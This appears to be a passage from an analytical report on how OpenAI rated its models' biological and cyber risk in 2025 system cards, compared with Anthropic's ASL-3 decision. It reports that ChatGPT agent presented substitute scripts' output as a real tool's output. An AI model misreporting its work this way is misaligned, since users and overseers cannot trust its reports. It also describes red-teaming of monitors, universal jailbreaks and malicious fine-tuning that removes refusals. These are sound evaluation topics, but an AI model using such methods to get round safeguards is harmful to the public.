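Calling models "on the cusp" of High means claiming that their uplift is just below the threshold and forecasting that a later model will cross it. Rising test scores can support the forecast even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, but they are much weaker evidence that current models are still below it.

The phrase "on the cusp" had no formal status in version 1 of the Preparedness Framework. A model just below the High threshold was still rated Medium, so the requirements for High did not apply. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and developing harder evaluations. It also encouraged others to prepare for a world with much lower "informational barriers", for instance by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

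OpenAI deserves credit for giving this warning before its rules required it to do anything. But the warning also let it acknowledge a serious trend while releasing the product under the existing rating.

### o3 and o4-mini: the same phrase under new rules

OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, one day after version 2 of the framework and the first card under it. The Safety Advisory Group determined that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in any category. OpenAI repeated its February passage on biology almost word for word, including "on the cusp" and the expectation that models would cross the threshold soon.

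The new framework, Version 2, has no Medium level, so OpenAI could no longer say that helping experts met a named threshold. OpenAI restored the o1-preview card's comment that the risk from helping experts is limited. "On the cusp" was now the only indication of how close the models were to High.

OpenAI reported four biology tests instead of six. It reasonably left out BioLP-bench and WMDP Biology, the two it had considered contaminated, but it also reported no expert opinion on novices and no study of novel threats. Version 2 defines High by the help a model gives novices, but the first card to apply that definition contains no direct evidence about novices.

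Every model, including GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40 percent on the virology test. Since GPT-4o passes by this standard, the test cannot show that o3 is close to High unless OpenAI explains how far above average a model has to be. On the tacit knowledge test, all the models plotted except o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus. The helpful-only models again scored above 20 percent at each stage of the long-form test, and OpenAI again said the test was reaching saturation.

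The important change was on ProtocolQA, where the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored above the median expert (42 percent) but below the expert consensus (54 percent). Seven weeks earlier, the best deep research score had been 28 percent. The other versions of o3 and o4-mini remained below the median expert, but the helpful-only version matters most for a capability rating. The clearest evidence against a High rating in February had therefore become much weaker by April, while OpenAI's wording stayed the same.

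OpenAI's statement that the models did not reach High was also stronger than its evidence. It again called its evaluations a lower bound, so the models' true ability could have been above the threshold. To rule that out, OpenAI needed an upper limit on what the models could do, but it published neither such a limit nor the indicative thresholds for its biology tests. It could have written instead that it had no definitive evidence of a High capability.

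OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access to test biological capabilities, but did not report their findings, which might have helped to fill this gap. The outside results it did summarise came from three other organisations and concern autonomy, deception and cybersecurity.

Because the models were below High, OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report. It still introduced an automated monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. Human testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get such answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four (98.7 percent). OpenAI noted that the simulation did not account for attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those.

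### Complaints about the testing and the reports

Five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

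The report also concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialised data to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the commitment but said, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator, that "the public deserves to know" if OpenAI was not following through. The o3 card only partly addresses this concern. OpenAI used additional training to create a helpful-only model, in which refusals are removed, but this is different from teaching a model more biology.

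In reply, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

On 9 June, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong test results and then concluded, without explaining why, that their models were safe. OpenAI did not say how it had decided that its models were only on the cusp of High, what results would change that judgement, or how it converted test scores into uplift. He thought o3's results "seem to suggest" dangerous biological capabilities and "certainly don't seem to rule it out".

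Some of his details are wrong or too simple. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on all three tests other than the long-form one. That overlooks the expert consensus baseline on two of them, and on ProtocolQA only one version of o3 beat even the median expert. He also gave deep research's score on professional hacking exercises as 70 percent without the internet, but OpenAI's text gives 70 percent with browsing and 47 percent without. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, an earlier version of his case, he wrote that OpenAI claimed its models "don't meaningfully uplift novices", which paraphrases a more hedged passage.

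These errors don't affect his main point. OpenAI needed to explain why a model with such scores was rated below High, and it did not. It does not appear to have replied to him publicly. A commenter on his post offered a possible defence, that high standards for declaring a model dangerous are reasonable because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. If so, a model could do very well on the tests and still be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI could have made that argument in its card and said which results would overturn it.

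Four days later, Ho and Berg (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They thought a low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, but a high score was "highly ambiguous". Multiple-choice tests cannot measure manual skill, and most evaluations reveal little about how an attacker would get access to a laboratory. They also questioned ProtocolQA, the test behind the result in the o3 card that had looked most reassuring. Its makers insert artificial errors into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear what success or failure on the test means.

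Ho and Berg did not think the available tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought the tests couldn't rule this out either, so they largely supported Anthropic's decision in May to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic had made that decision because it could not clearly rule out that the model had the capability those protections were meant to address. OpenAI had faced similar uncertainty about o3 in April and had put it below the threshold. The two companies use different definitions and tests, but they also handled uncertainty differently.

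Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini. They also found that OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. More tests would not necessarily have settled the question. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, defends automated tests as useful evidence in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, but accepts that uplift studies with people would be the strongest evidence.

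Other researchers found gaps in what developers disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. In October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and concluded that developers still needed to be more transparent.

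### The June 2025 warning

On 18 June, OpenAI made its forecast more prominent. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it wrote that it expected that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology", but that current models such as o3 remained below High. Heidecke was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, saying he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High, but OpenAI gave no date.

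OpenAI promised that if a model reached High, "we won't release it until we're confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". This restated version 2, which also left unclear how confident OpenAI had to be. OpenAI was more concrete about biology in a footnote, where it said the safeguards would have to "bar users from gaining expert capabilities" that could cause severe harm. It said this might mean delaying a release, restricting who could use the model or switching off features.

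OpenAI had already begun to put the safeguards in place, and early versions were running on o3. It trained its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to give only general answers to legitimate questions whose details a novice could misuse. Monitors on all products using its most advanced models blocked suspicious biological conversations and could send them to human reviewers. OpenAI could suspend users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It was also protecting the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model without these restrictions. To find weaknesses in the safeguards, it was pairing biologists with people skilled at getting round them. It planned to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models.

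Heidecke told Axios that catching 99 percent of harmful uses would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". The monitor in the April card had caught 98.7 percent of a deliberately difficult set. By his standard the monitor needed to improve, although ordinary misuse might be easier to catch, and he expected human reviewers to stop some of what the automated systems missed.

OpenAI published no new test scores with the June post. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a biological weapon, which comes close to conceding what its critics had argued that month. It said it was investing in laboratory studies of whether novices could complete harmless stand-in tasks with a model's help. Such studies could test the forecast directly, but the decision to rate a model High was OpenAI's, and it could make that decision without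 waiting for the results. A month later, it rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, so the rating did not confirm the forecast.

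## July and August 2025: High "as a precaution" for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI gave its first High rating on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a tool that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. The agent came from the same family of models as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High three months earlier. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, OpenAI's stated threshold for High, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

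In April, OpenAI had said that o3 did not reach High. It now made no such claim about its newest model. OpenAI did not say that it couldn't rule out a High capability, but the precaution makes little sense if it could.

When OpenAI paraphrased its threshold, it also left out the framework's comparison with the tools of 2021. A reader who instead compares the agent with other chatbots of 2025 will probably underestimate the gain as the framework measures it.

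### The argument that small steps add up

OpenAI gave the rating because of an "incremental improvement" over earlier models that were already "on the cusp" of High. It argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold is 20 points of uplift, and four successive models provide 12, 15, 18 and 21 points (the numbers are invented). A trial accurate to within 5 points either way couldn't distinguish any model from the one before. A company that only checked whether each new model was clearly more dangerous than the last would therefore never raise its rating, even though the fourth model is over the threshold. The same trial could distinguish the fourth model from the first, so the remedy is to compare new models with a fixed earlier one.

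But the trial would put the fourth model somewhere between 16 and 26 points, which doesn't show whether it is over the threshold. To conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, a company needs to know the size of the steps and how far away the threshold was at the start. OpenAI published neither. Its argument supports caution about a model near the threshold, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed it.

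The argument also doesn't explain the timing. o3 was a step up from o1, and OpenAI already considered its models to be on the cusp in February, so the same reasoning could have justified a High rating in April. By July, OpenAI had more of its biology safeguards in place than in April, but it did not give this as a reason for the rating.

### What the tests found

OpenAI ran four automated biology tests, all of which it had used for o3.

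| Test | ChatGPT agent | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Above 20% at each of five stages, as was o3 with browsing | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models | 40%, the human average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Highest of any model, but below 42% | 42%, median expert; 54%, expert consensus |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | 63%, expert at the 80th percentile; 80%, expert consensus |

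ChatGPT agent scored higher than every earlier model only on ProtocolQA, and that result depends on a correction to an earlier score. In April, OpenAI had reported 43 percent for the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. In July, it lowered that score after "further decontamination efforts", which are meant to remove answers a model could have looked up, and every model was again below the median expert. The strongest evidence in April that OpenAI's models were approaching High had therefore partly disappeared by the time OpenAI gave a High rating. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High with a score below 42 percent, after it had placed o3 below High with an originally published score of 43 percent.

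Signature Science, the contractor that had tested deep research in February, tested whether ChatGPT agent could also help design novel threats. Its experts found that the agent summarised the published literature well but gave no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts reached Critical, whereas in February it had reported that none reached High or Critical. The change in wording may reflect version 2 of the framework, which counts novel threats only at Critical.

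The findings from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that supplied the virology questions, were more concerning. Eight members of its AI group used the helpful-only agent and found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that didn't require searching many sources, but better on tasks that did. They thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious actor.

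Their strongest result came from World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended on thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had o3's 15 percent chance on each question, it would get four or more right about 5 percent of the time. Choosing questions that o3 usually failed also biases the comparison against o3. The improvement is probably real, but ten questions are too few to measure its size.

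The other SecureBio results were mixed:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 easier questions and failed the 15 hard ones, as o3 did.
- On two unpublished tests, of work with human pathogens and of molecular biology, it did worse than o3. OpenAI's product had apparently changed during testing and was answering after about 15 seconds instead of working through a long search, so these scores mean little.
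- On a task about acquiring a pathogen, it partly succeeded and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. o3 had done the same.

Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found it better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and at handling a request with many parts all at once.

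OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to an expert on knowledge questions but was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. The experts saw "substantial potential" for uplift, mostly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, though they worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

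These opinions are the most relevant evidence in the card because the experts considered what different kinds of user could do. But there was no control group, and the experts described the clearest gains for people with more experience than the novices described in the definition of High. Overall, the results support OpenAI's description of an incremental improvement, mostly in finding and combining published information.

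### A trial with novices, but with the safeguards on

The card's safeguards section also reports a controlled test on novices. OpenAI recruited experienced testers with no biosafety background, then contractors trained in other sciences. Each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long questions about producing a dangerous agent. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other. Each condition had between 33 and 48 people.

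On the first topic, the average score was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it. On the second, it was 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. Given OpenAI's margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain on the first topic, and from a 13-point loss to an 11-point gain on the second.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 15 points in this trial. It tested whether the effect was larger than that, got a non-significant result and concluded that the agent had no large effect. The data support that conclusion, unlike the one in OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, so testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would give about 0.05 and 0.01.

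The trial is still weak evidence about whether the model was High. That rating concerns the model without its safeguards, but participants used a pre-release version of the product, not the helpful-only model. They may have gained little because the model couldn't help or because it refused to. A third group using the helpful-only agent would have let OpenAI separate the two explanations, and OpenAI had already given novices such a model in its GPT-4o trial the year before. An hour is also very short, since OpenAI thought an attacker would have to use the model for weeks or months.

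### "Treat as" and the safeguards it activated

In April, the Safety Advisory Group "determined" that o3 did not reach High. In July, OpenAI followed the group's recommendation and "decided to treat" ChatGPT agent as High. "Determined" describes a finding about the model, while "decided to treat" describes the company's choice. The card's statement about ChatGPT agent would therefore still be true if a laboratory study later showed that the agent gave novices no help at all, though the precaution would have been unnecessary.

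Readers easily lost this distinction. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although she reported OpenAI's caveat further down. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) uses "might" in its first sentence but not in its headline. OpenAI's staff also varied the verb. Boaz Barak, a researcher there, wrote that ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI had "classified" as High, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent is standing by*.

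The precautionary rating activated the kinds of safeguard that OpenAI had described in June, including trained refusals, monitoring and bans. Two monitors checked all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether it was safe to show the user. OpenAI also offered outside researchers a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards on many questions. It designed the system to stop experts as well as novices from getting help with known threats.

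OpenAI judged that these measures sufficiently minimized the risk. When biologists tried to extract dangerous answers, the model, relying on its training alone, responded safely 88 percent of the time. The second monitor caught 84 percent of dangerous content in a test set that OpenAI had made deliberately hard, partly by including cases that an earlier version had missed. Both figures fall short of the "near perfection" that Johannes Heidecke had called for in June. The monitors and the training back each other up, so the whole system should do better than either figure, but OpenAI gave no combined rate.

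Outside testers found weaknesses too. The UK AI Security Institute identified seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched them all but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the card. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours and warned that relying on monitors could create a single point of failure. The group still thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested.

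### GPT-5: High, and still "on the cusp"

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5. It combined several models, and a router sent each question to either a fast model, gpt-5-main, or a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. In the introduction to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI repeated its July rating almost word for word, this time for gpt-5-thinking.

Further into the card, OpenAI gave a different reason for the High rating. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability", and that it was applying the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". OpenAI had argued in July that small steps could carry a model over the threshold, but in August it placed the model just short of the threshold and rated it High mainly because later versions were likely to be stronger.

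OpenAI had now used "on the cusp" when rating deep research Medium, when finding that o3 did not reach High, and when rating gpt-5-thinking High. There is a good practical case for the August decision, since removing safeguards and then restoring them for the next update would be risky and pointless. But the rating then reflects plans for future models as much as it describes the current one.

OpenAI did not extend the High rating to the whole GPT-5 system. It described gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gave no biology verdict for it. Its biology safeguards covered all traffic for gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, but OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main as covered. This implies that OpenAI considered gpt-5-main to be below High. That may well have been right, but the system card does not state a finding that readers can check.

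The new test results hardly differ from o3's. SecureBio ran each of its written tests ten times and reported these averages.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
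| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | None given |

SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking was broadly similar to o3, and its tests of longer tasks supported this. On designing DNA fragments, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 out of 1, while o3's scored 1. On designing virology plasmids, they scored 0.825 and 0.830 respectively. On automating laboratory work, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, below both o3 and the human baseline at 0.22.

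The models outscore human experts by a wide margin, but o3 already did so in April. In the table, the helpful-only version scored almost 11 points lower than the standard one on the pathogen test, which casts doubt on helpful-only models as a measure of full ability. OpenAI does not explain the gap in the card. The extra training may have damaged some of the model's knowledge, in which case the helpful-only scores understate its full ability.

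OpenAI's own tests had similar results. o3 still had the highest score for tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent had the highest on ProtocolQA, where every model remained below the median expert. OpenAI switched to a harder version of the virology test, which lowered the median expert's score to 22.1 percent. All the models scored higher than that.

The most useful addition was TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications so that a model could not look them up. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake. OpenAI gave the test to 12 other experts and set their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold. It had published no such threshold for o3's biology tests. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3 (one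 or two of the 156 questions), but did not say in the text whether the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI reported no new trial with novices for GPT-5. It cited its "novice uplift safeguard test" as reassurance that users couldn't extract dangerous information bit by bit, but the only such test in the two system cards used ChatGPT agent. The US and UK government institutes evaluated GPT-5's biological capabilities, but OpenAI did not publish their findings.

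OpenAI had therefore rated o3 below High in April but in August treated as High a model with about the same measured ability. Neither card revises o3's rating. The scores moved too little to explain the change by themselves, so OpenAI must also have become more cautious about the same kind of evidence.

### Anthropic's decision in May

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before ChatGPT agent's release. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed that threshold, but "could not rule out the need" for the protections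 and adopted them as "a precautionary measure".

Both companies applied safeguards to a model whose danger they had not established. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, put this more plainly than either company's report. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". In a comment reproduced in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader still asked how a model that reaches ASL-3 differs from one that is treated as if it had.

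Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy required stronger protections if its models had reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. Uncertainty near the threshold was therefore enough to trigger the protections. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so its precaution was discretionary.

Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" in its announcement, as quoted by Ho and Berg. OpenAI did not say in either card what result would lead it to withdraw a High rating.

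Anthropic also had some direct evidence about uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, credits Anthropic with one such trial and the other six, including OpenAI, with none. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

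The online primer *Claude 4* reports that the internet group scored 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, which is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. If the internet group's true score had been 22 percent, the ratio would have passed the limit, so Anthropic had good reason to say that it couldn't rule the capability out. The trial was small and tested planning, not laboratory work, but Anthropic had a measured uplift and a stated limit to compare it with. OpenAI published neither for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

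Anthropic also had reasons other than test results for its decision. After releasing its previous model, it had already decided to protect the next one in advance, partly to practice using the safeguards. OpenAI gave much the same reason in August when it cited "organizational readiness". Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, whereas OpenAI described its own model's gain as incremental. But testers also saw the Claude models make "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*.

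### Welcome and doubts

Some biosecurity specialists approved of OpenAI's decision. Teran wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. She praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called its approach a model for other developers. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch people misusing the system.

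Sceptics of AI biorisk had a more basic objection, that models only provide information people could find with a search engine. When the agent came out, Barak wrote that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today", as Nolan reported, and called the risk "very real". He acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

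The published evidence supports his conclusion about safeguards better than his reply to the sceptics. The agent's clearest advantage over o3 was in searching the literature, so a skilled searcher could also have found much of the information it added. Finding it faster may still matter a great deal, since the seven experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes. A novice also might not know what to search for. But OpenAI had not compared novices using the helpful-only agent with novices using a search engine, which was the comparison needed to answer the sceptics.

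Others worried that the precaution was voluntary. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI for acting, but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces of AI companies" and noted that xAI had released Grok 4 the week before without publishing any safety information. In September, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* argued more broadly that OpenAI's chief executive could decide who carries out evaluations, what resources the evaluations get and whether they happen at all. This argument omits the board's power to reverse his decisions. However, version 2 does require High safeguards only for models that OpenAI has determined to be High, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that either ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking had reached that level.

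## August 2025: the claim that gpt-oss did not reach High

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the larger model, as released, "does not reach our indicative thresholds for High capability" in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI had also trained copies of that model to be as dangerous as it could make them. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity, "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack".

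Nineteen days earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. It said without qualification that gpt-oss did not reach High, a claim that requires evidence of an upper limit on what the model can do.

### Why open weights change the question

People who run gpt-oss on their own machines can train away its refusals, and OpenAI can't monitor or ban them. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access" once it released the model.

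A High rating would have required strong safeguards, and few safeguards still work once a model's weights are public, so a precautionary High rating would have been very hard to reconcile with publishing gpt-oss. A mistaken High rating would have meant some unnecessary monitoring for ChatGPT agent in July, but it would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss in August. OpenAI therefore had much more to lose from caution in August, at a time when the consequences of rating a model too low would have been irreversible. This doesn't show that OpenAI skewed the rating.

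Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the release itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, he wrote that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" when it published the weights, although he thought the company recognised the danger.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

OpenAI's researchers described the tests in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further, as a capable attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. According to press reports in April, OpenAI had run this kind of test only on older, less capable models.

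OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to search the web and gave it specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which early tests had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking challenges.

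The imagined attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

This method gets closer to an upper limit than the tests of o3 and ChatGPT agent did, because those tests removed a model's refusals without teaching it more biology. Wallace and colleagues still noted that an attacker might do better, because their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they had not tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

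OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data it had not cut in this way. OpenAI's researchers suggested, on this indirect evidence, that an attacker might gain little from adding biology data. But about half of each reduced dataset remained, so the result is only weak evidence about documents that the model never saw.

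### The biology results

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It reported most of the scores only in charts.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Lower | Within the noise of all three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
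| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above 63% (80th percentile), no higher than 80% (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below 42% (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher | Below 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| SecureBio's four written tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing | No average given |

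Wallace and colleagues summarised these results by saying that the fine-tuned model "underperforms" o3. That is fair for OpenAI's own tests but less so for SecureBio's, where the two models scored about the same. SecureBio also ran longer tasks and probed the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's overall finding was that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "reliability and depth". The fine-tuned model was probably slightly weaker than o3, by a margin that varied from test to test.

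OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not reach High depends heavily on the two troubleshooting tests. In its detailed findings, OpenAI said that the model "does not yet meet high indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging tasks", which is narrower than the overall claim. The model had passed at least one expert baseline on the long-form and tacit knowledge questions.

Both troubleshooting tests are small. Wallace and colleagues scored models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, so a score in the thirties has a margin of error of about 13 points. A model could fall a little short of the 36.4 percent threshold and still be as good as the experts who set it. OpenAI also did not report a trial with novices.

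### The cybersecurity results

The evidence in cybersecurity was much stronger. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose among several next steps, but no method added more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

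OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy. Every model scored zero without help. The paper implies that the models had some success when OpenAI gave them hints, but OpenAI wrote in the card that they had none even with hints. Either result falls far short of automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which is one of the ways a model can reach High.

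Fine-tuning helped so little because the original model already complied with every cybersecurity task and rarely benefited from browsing. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

The cybersecurity evidence meets Luca Righetti's standard for ruling out a capability, which is clear failure on a test clearly easier than the real task. OpenAI expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five networks, which were simpler than those of real companies. The biology evidence does not meet that standard, because the model beat expert baselines on some tests and fell short by unstated amounts on others. Wallace and colleagues accordingly placed every model they evaluated "meaningfully below" High in cybersecurity, but in biology they said only that fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average below o3.

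OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, because it thought that further training was unlikely to bring it near High.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI said it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, introduced TroubleshootingBench and updated its virology test.

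METR (2025) published its own account of the review on 23 October. It had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, while METR counted 8. OpenAI would consider only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, but said its conclusions did not change.

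METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. It noted that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, ProtocolQA, look especially important. Reviewers wanted to know why ProtocolQA carried so much weight. One recommendation was to drop it from the thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying ProtocolQA provided a "unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap.

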